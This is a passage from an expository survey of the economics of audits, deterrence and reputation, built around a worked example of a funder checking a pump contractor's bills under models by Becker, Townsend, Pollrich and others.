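Judges commonly held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and early statistical work on seven American felonies pointed the same way. Using his framework, Becker concluded from this that real offenders like risk rather than being risk neutral, so a 1.25% chance of losing $100,000 deters them less than a 12.5% chance of losing $10,000. The best policy then combines a moderate probability of punishment with a moderate penalty.

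A more basic limit is that people cannot pay fines larger than their wealth. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, conclude that with risk-neutral offenders the best fine takes everything the offender has, and any further deterrence has to come from the probability of detection. If the contractor owns only $4,000, the funder must visit in a quarter of months, however large the fine in the contract.

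Polinsky and Shavell also find that the authorities should leave some harmful acts undeterred. When deterrence is nearly complete, an extra audit would stop only people whose gain is almost as large as the harm they cause, so society saves money and loses little by skipping it. This conclusion depends on counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society. A funder that gives no weight to the contractor's profits from fraud would audit more.

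Very large fines also impose risk on people who dislike it. Polinsky and Shavell show that this can justify a smaller fine and more frequent detection, even though enforcement costs more. However, if the authorities fine only people who fall below a set standard, and never make mistakes, everybody complies and nobody bears any risk, so the maximum fine is best again.

Mistakes therefore matter a great deal. If the engineer wrongly flags a share *e* of good repairs, an honest contractor sometimes loses *g* + *f* too, and the threshold becomes

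*q*\* = *g* / [(*d* − *e*)(*g* + *f*)]

With a 5% false alarm rate, audits must come slightly more often, in 13.3% of months instead of 12.5% with the $9,000 fine, and in 1.33% instead of 1.25% with the $99,000 fine. Wrongful findings cost an honest contractor an average of about $67 a month with either fine. With the smaller fine, the contractor loses $10,000 about once every 12 years, which a solvent business might survive. With the larger fine, about one honest contractor in 13 would lose $100,000 within ten years and probably go bankrupt. A careful contractor would want more than an extra $67 a month to accept that risk, and some of the best might refuse the contract.

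People may also be unwilling to impose a penalty they think excessive, a possibility Becker raised about judges and juries. If the funder's board enforces the $99,000 fine in only one case out of ten, and lets the contractor off entirely in the others, the threshold goes back up to 12.5%, the same as with a $9,000 fine enforced every time. Polinsky and Shavell also note that heavier sanctions may lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. If the larger fine leads the contractor to buy convincing fake pistons, and the engineer then spots only 20% of false bills, the threshold rises from 1.25% to 5%.

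Becker correctly describes the trade-off but assumes that the principal can set the penalty and the chance of detection independently. In practice, a funder probably does best with a penalty that the contractor can pay and the board will enforce.

### Paying more instead of checking more

A principal can still punish an agent who cannot pay a fine by withholding generous pay. In Fallah and Jordan's *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), a principal sets the agent's pay and the probability of a random inspection, which shows whether the agent took a costly safety step. An agent who skipped the step loses his pay if an inspection reveals this or an accident happens.

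Suppose that sealing a well properly costs the contractor $200, and an unsealed well has a 5% chance of visible contamination. At a fee of $1,000, the contractor keeps $800 if he seals the well. If he doesn't, he collects the $1,000 only if there is neither contamination nor an inspection. The funder has to inspect about 16% of wells to make sealing worthwhile. At a fee of $2,000, inspecting about 5% is enough, but the higher fee saves the funder money only if each inspection costs more than $9,500.

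Fallah and Jordan find that as inspections become more expensive, the principal should inspect less often and pay the agent more. If the safety step itself becomes more expensive, pay should also rise, but the best inspection rate can rise or fall, because the higher pay may be enough by itself to motivate the agent. When they divided a limited inspection budget among agents who differed only in inspection cost, the best plan could leave many of the expensive ones uninspected, so agents can gain by making themselves hard to inspect.

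### Why a loan is an audit policy

Robert Townsend published the best-known contract model of audits in 1979, and economists call the approach costly state verification. In the model, only the borrower knows how much his business has earned, but the lender can pay for an inspection to find out. Without inspections, the borrower would always claim to have earned nothing, so nobody would lend to him. Townsend asked which contract gets the lender its money back with the least spending on inspections, assuming the contract specifies in advance which reports trigger one.

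All reports that don't trigger an inspection must require the same repayment, *R*, because otherwise the borrower would always choose the one with the smallest repayment. A borrower whose report does trigger an inspection can't owe more than *R*, or he would make one of the other reports and pay *R* instead. The more the lender collects when it inspects, the lower *R* can be, and the fewer borrowers will fall short of it. The lender should therefore take everything the business earned whenever it inspects.

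This is an ordinary debt contract. The borrower pays a fixed sum if he can. If he can't, the lender pays to audit the books and takes whatever the borrower has.

For example, a workshop is equally likely to earn any amount from nothing to $100,000. The owner borrows $30,000, and an inspection costs $5,000. The owner must promise to repay $40,000 for the lender to break even. The workshop earns less than that, and is inspected, 40% of the time, so on average inspections cost $2,000 and the owner keeps $18,000. If the lender instead took a fixed share of the earnings, it would have to inspect every time. It would need 70% of the earnings to break even, and the owner would keep only $15,000 on average.

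The debt contract uses inspections only where someone could gain by lying. A borrower gains by understating earnings, so the lender checks low reports. For the same reason, a funder whose pump contractor could gain by overstating the work done should check bills for pistons but not bills for cleaning.

### Audits by chance

Townsend's lender inspects every default. Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) and Mookherjee and Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) later showed that a lender or tax collector can often do better by inspecting at random.

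The deterrence threshold is lower when the agent has less to gain by lying. Suppose the workshop owner has a trading licence, worth $40,000 to him and nothing to the lender, which he loses if an inspection catches him lying. If he reports no earnings, he saves at most $40,000 by lying, and being caught would cost him that saving plus the licence. A 50% chance of inspection is enough to deter him. If he reports $20,000, he can save at most $20,000, and a 33% chance is enough. If he reports $30,000, 20% is enough. The average cost of inspections falls from $2,000 to about $600, and the owner still tells the truth. In Border and Sobel's model, too, the chance of an audit falls as the agent's reported income rises.

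Random inspection deters lying only if the borrower has something left to lose. Under the original debt contract, a borrower who defaults honestly keeps nothing, so he may as well lie and hope that no inspector comes. If he has no licence to lose, only guaranteed inspection will stop him.

Both papers avoid this problem by rewarding agents whom an audit finds truthful. A bonus of *b* for every clean audit changes the pump funder's threshold to *g*/[*d*(*g* + *f* + *b*)], so a dollar of bonus deters as much as a dollar of fine. For the contractor with only $4,000 to lose, a $5,000 bonus cuts the visits needed from 25% of months to 12.5%. The bonuses would cost $625 a month on average, but the funder could cut the ordinary fee by the same amount and leave an honest contractor no worse off, provided he can wait for the money.

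*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that Townsend's audits take place before the principal allocates anything, while many real audits come afterwards. A funder that audits before paying can withhold the money, but one that audits later has to recover it from a contractor who may have spent it, so the actual punishment may be smaller than the one set in the contract.

### Checking without money

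Sometimes the principal can check claims but cannot charge for anything or fine anyone. For example, when a ministry decides which district should get a drilling rig, every district wants the rig and has a reason to exaggerate its need, and the ministry can punish a lie only by withholding the rig.

In the threshold formula, *f* is then zero, so *q*\* is 100% even with perfect checks, and the ministry has to check any claim that wins the rig on its merits. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, found that the principal can still save on checks by choosing a favoured agent in advance. That agent gets the good without a check unless somebody else makes a strong enough claim. Then the principal checks the claim with the highest value net of the checking cost, and hands over the good if the claim is true.

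Suppose the rig is worth anything from nothing to $100,000 in each of two districts, and a check costs $8,000. The ministry favours the northern district. If the southern district claims less than $40,000, the north gets the rig unchecked, which is worth $50,000 on average. If the south claims exactly $40,000, giving the rig to the district where it is worth more would yield $58,000 on average, but the $8,000 check cancels the gain. If the south claims more than $40,000, the check is worth its cost.

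Neither district can gain by lying. If the south exaggerates, either it still loses to the north, or it wins and fails the check. The north's claim doesn't matter when the south's is low, and when the south's is high, the north faces a check if it wins. The ministry saves money because it is willing to give the rig to the north without knowing whether the north needs it most.

The problem changes if a single agent knows about all the options and the principal must decide how far to trust him. In Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues' *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), the agent knows the value of every option, has his own favourites, and can lie about the value of the one he proposes. The principal can inspect any option at a cost. One simple policy is to ask the agent for a single proposal, inspect it, and accept it if it meets a standard announced in advance. Another is to ignore the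 agent and search alone.

Either policy can do arbitrarily badly by itself. If there are hundreds of villages and a new well would help only one of them, a funder searching alone will pay for many visits, while an adviser who knows the villages could lead it to the right one in a single visit. But if a visit costs more than the funder could gain from it, the funder should choose a village without inspecting any. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that when advice is free, the better of the two policies always achieves at least a third of what the best possible policy would, and at least half if every option costs the same to inspect. These guarantees cover the worst case, including the worst possible preferences for the agent to have, so a principal who knows something about the agent's interests may do much better.

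### Many agents and a limited number of audits

With several agents, the chance that one is audited can depend on what the others do. Suppose ten contractors each look after a pump, and four of the pumps need a piston this month. The engineer can visit one contractor, chosen at random from those who billed for a piston. The fine is $9,000, so the threshold audit probability is 12.5%.

If the only other piston bills are the four honest ones, a contractor who sends a false one faces a 20% chance of a visit, which is enough to deter him. But if all ten contractors bill for pistons, each faces only a 10% chance, and cheating pays. Both situations are equilibria, so the same fine and the same engineer can produce complete honesty or complete fraud, depending on what the contractors expect one another to do.

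Das and colleagues design audits for the pessimistic case, in which the agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. Their motivating example is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit open only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't verify every claim, so it announces an audit probability for each possible report.

Das and colleagues find a minimum audit budget below which no policy can prevent everybody from making the most lucrative claim. For the ten contractors, it is 1.25 visits a month. With two visits a month, each contractor faces a 20% chance of a visit even if all ten bill for pistons, so universal cheating would not last. A funder that can afford only one visit could announce that it will visit one of seven named contractors. Those seven would each face at least a 14% chance and stay honest, while the other three could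 cheat freely. Polinsky and Shavell mention a similar proposal to audit only taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters.

If there are several possible lies, an audit policy also has to stop agents from switching between them. In the model by Das and colleagues, every liar makes the false claim with the highest expected payoff. Suppose a benefit pays 1, 2 or 3 depending on need, and the penalty for a false claim is the payment plus 1.5. To keep the least needy honest, the agency must audit about 29% of claims for 2 and just over 44% of claims for 3. If it audited only claims for 3, liars would claim 2 instead. It never needs to audit claims for 1, because nobody gains by falsely claiming the smallest payment.

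Das and colleagues also show that a policy set exactly at the threshold is fragile. In one of their examples, half the population is entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the threshold audit rate for claims of 2 is 25%. Just above 25%, everybody tells the truth and the principal's payoff is almost 1.9. At exactly 25%, people entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and if they all lie, the payoff falls to 0.25. A real principal has to estimate *g*, *f* and *d*, so it should leave a wider margin than the theory requires.

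Auditing enough to make everyone honest may not be worthwhile for the principal. When nearly everyone is entitled to the largest payment, most audits of large claims fall on honest people, and in the simulations the best policy was to let the others lie. Das and colleagues also prove that a heavier penalty never hurts the principal, who can cut the audit rate in proportion without changing anyone's behaviour. However, they assume that audits are always accurate and leave noisy verification to future work.

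### What happens without a binding promise

These results assume that the principal carries out the policy it announced. If it instead decides each month whether an audit is worth the money, it is back in the inspection game, where a heavier penalty reduces how often it audits but not how often the agent cheats.

Let *c* be the cost of an audit and *B* the principal's benefit from catching a deception. If the agent deceives with probability *s*, an audit is worth *sdB* on average. The principal will only randomise if this equals *c*, which requires

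*s*\* = *c* / (*dB*)

The agent will randomise only if the audit probability is exactly *q*\*. If a visit costs $300, catching cheating is worth $3,000 to the auditor, and a visit detects cheating 80% of the time, the contractor cheats in 12.5% of months, regardless of the size of the fine.

| Fine | Months with a visit | Months with a false bill | Average time between exposed false bills |
|---|---|---|---|
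| $4,000 | 25% | 12.5% | 40 months |
| $9,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 80 months |
| $99,000 | 1.25% | 12.5% | 800 months |

If a funder raised the fine from $9,000 to $99,000, exposed fraud would fall by 90% because the funder would audit a tenth as often. The larger fine makes a smaller chance of an audit enough to keep the contractor indifferent between cheating and being honest. The contractor would still cheat just as often, so the funder could mistake the fall in exposed fraud for a fall in cheating.

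Cheaper audits reduce cheating without changing how often the funder visits. If a visit cost $150, the contractor would cheat in only 6.25% of months, because the funder would be willing to visit on a weaker suspicion. A less perceptive engineer increases both cheating and visits. If she spots only 40% of false bills, the contractor cheats in 25% of months and, with the $9,000 fine, the funder visits in 25%.

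The finding that fines don't affect cheating depends on who receives them. The table assumes that the fine goes to someone other than the funder, such as the state. If the funder keeps it, a heavier fine makes catching the contractor more valuable, so *B* rises and cheating falls. The contractor then cheats in about 3% of months with the $9,000 fine and 0.4% with the $99,000 fine. The finding also depends on both sides being perfectly rational, as Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations showed.

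The funder would gain a lot if it could commit to a visit rate in advance. Suppose an undetected false bill costs it $3,000, which it recovers in full if it catches the contractor. Without commitment, visits and fraud together cost the funder $375 a month. If it could commit to visiting slightly more than 12.5% of the time, the $9,000 fine would keep the contractor from ever cheating, and the funder would pay only about $38 a month, all for visits. The funder visits about equally often in both cases. Commitment helps because it lets the funder keep visiting a contractor who has stopped cheating.

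### Making the promise believable

That is also why the promise is hard to believe, since a funder whose promise works is paying for visits that find nothing. Townsend's lender has the same problem. Under the debt contract, a borrower who says he has earned only $20,000 is telling the truth, so the lender could take the $20,000 and save the $5,000 an inspection costs. But borrowers who expected this would all report low earnings.

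Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, adds that outsiders can't easily enforce a funder's promise to audit at random. A month without a visit could mean that the funder broke the promise or that the random draw didn't call for a visit. A court also can't easily tell whether an auditor who visited made any effort.

One answer is to make skipping the audit as expensive as doing it. Fallah and Jordan describe a 1991 model by Jost in which, under the best contract, the principal either inspects or pays the agent what the inspection would have cost. The pump funder would then spend $300 every month, on either the engineer or the contractor. It could lower the contractor's ordinary fee to offset the payments it expects to make to him when it skips the audit.

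Another answer is to let the agent lie occasionally, so that audits remain worth doing. Suppose half of all pump repairs are hard and half are easy, hard repairs pay more, and only the contractor knows which are which. If he always told the truth, the funder would never check a repair he called hard, and he would start calling them all hard. But if he calls one easy repair in seven hard, then one in eight of the repairs he calls hard is really easy, which is the 12.5% suspicion at which a visit just pays for itself. Pollrich credits Khalil (1997) with showing, in a similar setting, that a principal who offers the agent a choice of contracts may benefit if the agent randomises between them.

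In Pollrich's solution, the agent tells a mediator whether his costs are high or low, and the mediator draws a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, and decides after the work is done whether to audit.

In the pump example, the contractor would truthfully tell the mediator that a repair was easy, and the mediator would still issue the contract for a hard repair one time in seven. A funder who saw a contract for a hard repair would again think there was a 12.5% chance that the repair was easy, and would be willing to pay for a visit.

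The mediator improves on a simple choice of contracts because the contractor no longer has to randomise. Somebody who chooses between two contracts at random must find them equally attractive, which restricts the terms the principal can offer. With a mediator, the contractor only has to prefer the lottery meant for him to the one meant for somebody else. Pollrich shows that a simple choice of contracts is generally not the best the principal can do, and suggests that negotiated rulemaking, in which a regulator and the firms it regulates work out rules together, could serve as the mediator.

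Mediation still requires some commitment, because the principal must not ask the mediator what the agent reported. A funder who sees a contract for a hard repair will want to ask what the contractor said, and if the contractor expects the mediator to answer, he will stop telling the truth. But it is probably easier to check that a funder uses an independent mediator than to check that the funder rolls its dice fairly every month.

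A principal who already trusts the agent has even less reason to audit. Suppose the funder puts the probability that the contractor is deceptive at 20%, as before, and cannot make a binding promise. A visit pays only if at least 12.5% of bills are false, and since the honest type never cheats, the deceptive type must cheat in 62.5% of months to keep the funder willing to visit. One clean audit halves the odds of deception and lowers the probability to 11%. After that, a visit isn't worth $300 even if a deceptive contractor cheated every month, unless the funder also values what it would learn for later decisions. A contractor who foresees this has good reason to fit the piston until the engineer has visited.

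## What a clean record proves if the agent chooses when to deceive

A contractor who can choose when to cheat will do so when the gain is large or a visit is unlikely, and behave when a good record is worth more to him than the gain from cheating. His rate of cheating will therefore vary from month to month. A clean audit still multiplies the odds of deception by 1 − *sd*, but *s* is now the chance that a deceptive contractor would have cheated in the particular month that the engineer checked.

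Suppose the engineer spots 80% of false bills. If a deceptive contractor was certain to cheat that month, a clean audit cuts the odds that the contractor is deceptive to a fifth of what they were. If he had only a 10% chance of cheating, the odds fall by 8%. If he would have fitted the piston anyway, as he did when he heard of the visit beforehand, the odds don't change, however often he cheats in other months.

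### Behaving like a friend until betrayal pays

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone who must decide whether to trust another person without knowing that person's motives. The other person may be a friend, who wants the same things, or an enemy, who doesn't. Only actions can show which, so an enemy who hopes to exploit trust later must first act like a friend by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful service. At some point it becomes worthwhile for him to exploit the trust he has built. Until then he is as useful as a friend, which is why Sobel thought that long-term arrangements could work without binding contracts.

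Suppose the pump contractor has five monthly jobs. On each of the first four, a false bill would gain him $1,000. The fifth is a solar pump, on which he could steal $10,000. The funder never recovers what he steals, and the only penalty if he is caught is losing future work. If the engineer visits in 10% of months, each false bill has an 8% chance of exposure. If she visits in 20%, the chance is 16%.

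In the fifth month a deceptive contractor always cheats, because he has no later work to lose. In the fourth, he weighs $1,000 now against the risk of losing $10,000 next month. At 8% his expected loss is $800, so he cheats, but at 16% it is $1,600, so he waits. The same reasoning applies to the first three months, so at 8% he cheats from the start and at 16% he is honest until the solar pump.

| | 8% chance of exposure | 16% chance of exposure |
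|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to a deceptive contractor, months 1–4 | $3,545 | $0 |
| Expected loss to a deceptive contractor, month 5 | $7,164 | $10,000 |
| Total | $10,709 | $10,000 |
| Probability of deception after four months without a finding (20% at the start) | 15% | 20% |

Doubling the visits prevents all the small frauds, but it also means that no deceptive contractors are caught before the solar pump. With the original number of visits, 28% would have been caught and removed by then, so most of the saving is lost in month five. A funder that starts out thinking there is a 20% chance the contractor is deceptive saves about $140 on average and spends about $120 more on visits in the first four months. Adding even more visits in those months wouldn't help, because even if the engineer came every month, a deceptive contractor would wait for the solar pump and the funder would still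 lose $10,000.

The contractor changes his behaviour when the chance of exposure passes 10%. At 9.9%, he cheats every month, and the engineer catches 34% of deceptive contractors before the solar pump. At 10.1%, he is honest for four months and she catches nobody. She therefore learns most by visiting as often as she can without deterring him. The employer in Cetemen and Dilmé's paper faces the same limit, because it has to keep its tests weak enough that a bad worker goes on shirking.

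A clean record also predicts poorly when the agent chooses when to deceive. With a fixed cheating rate, each month without a finding made a false bill the next month less likely. Here, with the higher rate of visits, the chance of a false bill is zero for four months and then 20% in the fifth, the month that matters most.

### When the funder can withhold the big job

The example assumed that the contractor would get the solar pump job as long as nobody had caught him. Suppose instead that the funder gives him the job only if the probability that he is deceptive is at most 15%, and that the engineer visits in 20% of months.

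If deceptive contractors always wait, a clean record is no evidence of honesty. The probability that a contractor is deceptive stays at 20%, and the funder now withholds the job. But if deceptive contractors always cheated in the first four months, half of them would be caught, and a contractor who wasn't caught would have only an 11% chance of being deceptive. The funder would then award him the job, so a deceptive contractor would do better to wait.

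Neither plan is stable, so both sides have to randomise. The contractor cheats in about 52% of the early months, just often enough that four months without a finding lower the probability of deception to 15%. At that probability, the funder is indifferent between awarding the job and withholding it, and it awards the job 62.5% of the time. A 16% risk of losing a 62.5% chance of $10,000 has an expected cost of exactly $1,000, so the contractor is indifferent between cheating and working honestly.

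The clean record is evidence again, because some deceptive contractors now fail to produce one. The funder's expected loss to a deceptive contractor falls to $6,250, although an honest one now misses out on the solar pump three times in eight. The record can at most make the funder barely willing to take the risk. If it were any more convincing, deceptive contractors would cheat less in the early months, which would make it less convincing.

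### Paying, checking or refusing

Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, study a similar relationship with no final round. A funder pays an agency in advance for one project after another. An honest agency always carries out the project, while a deceptive one can keep the money. In each round the funder can refuse to pay, pay without checking, or pay and enter the project in an audit programme, which inspects it with a fixed probability. When the agency decides what to do, it knows whether its project is in the programme but not whether it will be inspected.

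In Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's model, an inspection always reveals the truth, and the funder can't commit to a policy for later rounds. There are no fines or bonuses, and the funder can't recover stolen money, so the agency's only reason to be honest is the hope of further advances. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov point out that the United Nations Development Programme requires its staff to consider audit findings when deciding whether to withhold or reduce the next advance, but they don't claim that this shows their mechanism operating in practice.

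Suppose each advance pays for a well. A finished well is worth $10,000 to the funder, and the advance costs it $4,000. The audit programme costs $1,000 a round and inspects half of the wells. Both sides value a payoff next round at 90% of the same payoff now. The funder's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the agency being honest, starts at 50%.

The funder's policy depends on two cutoffs. The upper one, which Ablyatifov and Lukyanov call the trust threshold, is

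1 − (cost of the programme / value of a project)

or 90% here. Above it the funder pays without checking. For an agency already trusted this much, the programme is useful only because it makes a deceptive agency build the well. At 90% trust, that is a 10% chance of saving a $10,000 well, which exactly covers the $1,000 cost. At higher trust it doesn't.

The funder refuses to pay if its trust in the agency is below the lower cutoff of 13.8%. At the cutoff, the $5,000 cost of an advance and the programme equals the funder's expected return, counting both this round's well and the chance that a good inspection result leads to a relationship worth $50,000. An honest agency that starts below the cutoff never gets an advance, so it cannot prove itself. Without the programme, however, the funder would refuse any agency below 40%.

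Between the cutoffs, the funder puts every project in the programme until an inspector comes, which takes two rounds on average.

### One informative inspection

At 50% trust, a deceptive agency in the programme builds the well with probability one in nine and otherwise steals the money. The first inspection therefore finds a well about 56% of the time. A deceptive agency is a ninth as likely as an honest one to pass, so passing divides the odds of deception by nine and raises trust from 50% to 90%. If the inspector finds no well, trust drops to zero and the agency never gets another advance. Rounds without an inspection leave trust unchanged.

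As with the solar pump, the deceptive agency cheats just often enough that a clean result brings the funder to exactly 90%. At that point the funder is indifferent between checking and not checking, so it chooses at random. It leaves the project out of the programme in 22% of rounds, and a deceptive agency, knowing this, steals the money in those rounds.

The figure of 22% comes from the agency's incentives. Stealing 22% of all future advances is worth about 2.2 advances today, once later ones are discounted. An agency that builds a well before its first inspection has a 50% chance that an inspector comes and sees it, and if so it enjoys this stream one round later. That makes honesty worth 2.22 × 0.5 × 0.9, or one advance, which is exactly what it could steal now. The general formula for the unaudited share is

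θ = (1 − β) / (βτ)

where β is the discount factor, here 0.9, and τ is the programme's inspection probability, here 0.5. The prospect of stealing later is what persuades a deceptive agency to be honest under audit.

Once trust has reached 90%, clean inspections stop being evidence. Honest and deceptive agencies both build every well in the programme, so both have the same chance of each possible outcome:

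- 22% of rounds are outside the programme and produce no report
- 39% are in the programme but get no inspection
- 39% bring an inspection, which finds a well

Trust is 90% after the first clean inspection and still 90% after the hundredth. If a deceptive agency instead stole 22% of advances at random, ten clean inspections would reduce the odds of deception by 92%.

The later inspections are still worth having because they keep the agency honest in the rounds they cover. Without them, a deceptive agency would steal every advance instead of about one in five. However, they provide no information about uninspected rounds.

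The funder can therefore get fewer wells from an agency it trusts more. When trust is just below 90%, every project is in the programme and deceptive agencies nearly always build, so almost every advance produces a well. An agency that starts with 91% trust never faces an inspection, and if it is deceptive it steals every time, so the funder should expect wells from only 91% of its advances to that agency.

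### Cheaper audits and fewer wells

Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's main result is that cheaper audits can leave the funder better off while reducing the number of projects agencies complete. The table shows the effect of halving the programme's cost in the example.

| | Programme costs $1,000 | Programme costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust threshold | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that a deceptive agency passes its first inspection | 11.1% | 5.3% |
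| Chance that an agency keeps its funding | 55.6% | 52.6% |
| Long-run share of rounds in which a well gets built | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Value of the relationship to the funder | $23,700 | $25,100 |

When audits are cheaper, the funder keeps using them at higher levels of trust, so a clean first inspection has to raise trust to 95%. Every honest agency still passes, so trust can only rise that far if fewer deceptive agencies pass. The missing wells are therefore all ones that deceptive agencies would have built under audit after passing their first inspection. The funder gains because it pays less for the programme and is less likely to end up supporting a thief.

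This comparison covers agencies that the funder would audit at either cost. Cheaper audits also lower the cutoff for refusing an agency from 13.8% to 12.3%, so the funder gives a chance to some agencies it would have refused, and they build wells that nobody would have built otherwise.

If the $1,000 programme inspected 75% of wells instead of 50% at the same total cost, the trust threshold would stay at 90% and just as many deceptive agencies would survive. But the funder would need to leave only 15% of rounds unaudited to keep those agencies honest in the rest. The share of rounds with a well would rise slightly to 54.7%, and the funder's value to $24,900.

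If each inspection costs the funder $2,000, inspecting 75% of wells raises the programme's cost to $1,500. The share of rounds with a well rises further, to 57.5%, but the value to the funder falls to about $23,500. An evaluator who judged these reforms by the number of wells would recommend the one that is worst for the funder and reject the one that is best.

The result is fragile. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov construct one equilibrium and don't rule out others. Their equilibrium still holds if inspections are sometimes inconclusive, but not if they sometimes accuse an honest agency. If honest and deceptive agencies both always build under audit, a bad report must be a false alarm, so it doesn't lower the funder's trust. A deceptive agency then loses nothing by stealing from an audited project, and the equilibrium fails. It also fails if the funder hides which projects are in the programme,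 because a deceptive agency can no longer steal only from the others.

### A reputation for keeping one's word

*A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) gives a result more favourable to the agent. The agent is a patient firm that faces a new customer in every round, announces what it intends to do, and then acts. The customer sees the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in each past round, but not what it promised or delivered in those rounds. The firm may be honest, in which case it chooses promises that suit it and keeps them whenever it can, or opportunistic, in which case it can break them.

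In their example, the firm's costs are low in half the rounds and high in the other half. Selling high quality to a trusting customer earns the firm 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when they are high. A firm known for always supplying high quality would earn nothing on average. A firm known for keeping its word would earn 0.5 on average, because it can announce low quality when costs are high and forgo the sale.

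Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently patient firm of either type earns almost as much in every equilibrium as it would if it could commit to its best policy. The proof's central step uses the rule that a clean audit is informative only if a deceiver would have deceived. A customer who doesn't trust an announcement must think it fairly likely that the firm is opportunistic and about to break its word. If the firm then keeps its word, she and later customers have to raise their opinion of it.

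Suppose the pump funder distrusts a promise whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that the contractor will break it. Each time he keeps a promise that the funder distrusted, the probability that he is honest rises by at least a ninth of its current value. If that probability started at 50%, he can keep at most six distrusted promises before the probability that he is deceptive falls below 10%. After that, the funder has no reason to distrust him.

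The argument works equally well for a deceptive contractor who keeps his word. The theorem guarantees that the principal will trust an agent with a clean record, whether or not the agent deserves it.

The result also requires that every combination of possible actions is sometimes the only one open to the firm. For instance, a contractor might occasionally be ill and unable to do good work. If the firm could always choose freely, there would be equilibria in which neither type earned anything, however well it behaved. The condition ensures that an honest firm sometimes makes each possible announcement, so customers can't treat a promise of high quality as proof of dishonesty.

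The firm must also usually know what it will be able to do, or honest firms will break too many promises. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers and then found that losses in newly acquired foreign businesses had wiped out the surplus.

Customers in this model check every promise, which a principal with occasional audits can't do. But the theorem also holds if customers see only a noisy signal of whether the firm kept its word. Random checks should satisfy that condition if the firm can't predict which promises they will cover. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's agency can tell when it is outside the programme, so it can break its word there without affecting its record.

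More information about the past can make a reputation harder to build. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, customers see every past promise and action. In one equilibrium, the opportunistic firm earns 1.75, although it could earn more than 1.8 if it could commit in advance. To look honest, it has to make the same promises as an honest firm, even if those promises suit the honest firm's costs better than its own. When customers see only whether it kept its word, it can choose promises it can profitably keep.

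### Why false reputations fade

Whether a false reputation can last for ever depends largely on how the principal monitors the agent. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, showed that with imperfect monitoring an agent can't indefinitely keep a reputation for behaviour that goes against its own interests.

Cripps and colleagues assume that the principal gets some signal of the agent's conduct in every round. Any signal can follow any action, so no single one is conclusive, but if the agent cheated at a steady rate, the principal could learn that rate from enough signals. The agent is either a type that always behaves well or a type that does what pays. If it is the second type, then in every equilibrium the probability the principal assigns to the well-behaved type eventually goes to zero.

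A deceptive agent must cheat at least some of the time, and this eventually shows up in its reports. If it always behaved exactly like an honest agent, its reports would be no evidence of its type, and the principal would attribute any bad report to chance. Bad reports would then have no consequences, so the agent would have no reason not to cheat.

A long good record makes this worse, because one bad report then raises little suspicion. The engineer's first bad report raised the probability that the pump contractor was deceptive from 20% to 68%. If years of good reports had brought that probability down to 0.1%, the same report would raise it to only 0.8%, and the funder would probably assume that the engineer had made a mistake. The contractor can therefore cheat now and then with little risk. But a second bad report would raise the probability to about 7%, a third to 38% and a fourth to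 84%, ignoring any good reports in between.

With perfect monitoring, a single deception reveals the agent's type and brings punishment, so the agent may never deceive and the principal may never learn its type. An audit that makes occasional mistakes can therefore reveal more in the long run than a perfect one, because the agent has less to fear from each deception.

This result seems to contradict the finding that a patient agent profits from its reputation in every equilibrium. Cripps and colleagues discuss the same tension with a theorem that Fudenberg and David Levine published in 1992. That theorem holds the principal's initial belief fixed and concerns how well a sufficiently patient agent does, counting from the first round, whereas Cripps and colleagues hold the agent's patience fixed and study what happens eventually. Both results can be true of one agent, which may enjoy a good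 reputation for so long that losing it hardly matters to the agent. The loss may still matter a good deal to whoever is relying on the agent by then. Cripps and colleagues don't establish how long the loss takes, so a principal with a five-year contract can't count on it happening in that time.

Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's deceptive agency keeps its reputation for ever because their model violates both assumptions about signals. An inspector never accuses an honest agency, so a finding of theft is conclusive. Rounds outside the programme produce no report, so no amount of data on them would show how often the agency steals, and it can steal in 22% of rounds without leaving statistical evidence.

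They also show that recurring news about the agency's type would eventually reveal that type, even if each piece were unreliable, as long as the news didn't depend on how the agency behaved. This suggests that a funder with a long record of clean audits should spend its next dollar on a different kind of check. A rough measure that also covers the unaudited rounds, such as the number of villagers drawing water, could reveal more than another perfect inspection of a well that the agency knew was in the programme. A deceptive agency would adapt to the new measure, but it would have fewer rounds in which it could safely steal.

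Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the principal's uncertainty. For example, the agent's type might change over time, as when an honest contractor runs into debt.

### When every type is tempted

Most of these models assume an honest type that never chooses to deceive, so one proven deception ends the agent's reputation for honesty. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) drops that assumption. In each round, a patient adviser recommends a high or a low action to a new client, who can see whether all earlier advice was true. The adviser always wants the client to take the high action. Lying troubles his conscience, and only he knows how much, but however much it troubles him, he would lie to a client who simply believed him.

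Suppose an expensive repair is necessary in 30% of rounds, and the adviser gains 1 whenever the client pays for it. If clients knew that he had no conscience, he could average at most 0.3. If they think he might be someone who loses 0.9 whenever he lies, a patient adviser with no conscience can average up to 0.58, according to Pei's formula. At that maximum, clients pay for the repair in about 58% of rounds, nearly twice as often as they need it, even though they find out about every lie afterwards.

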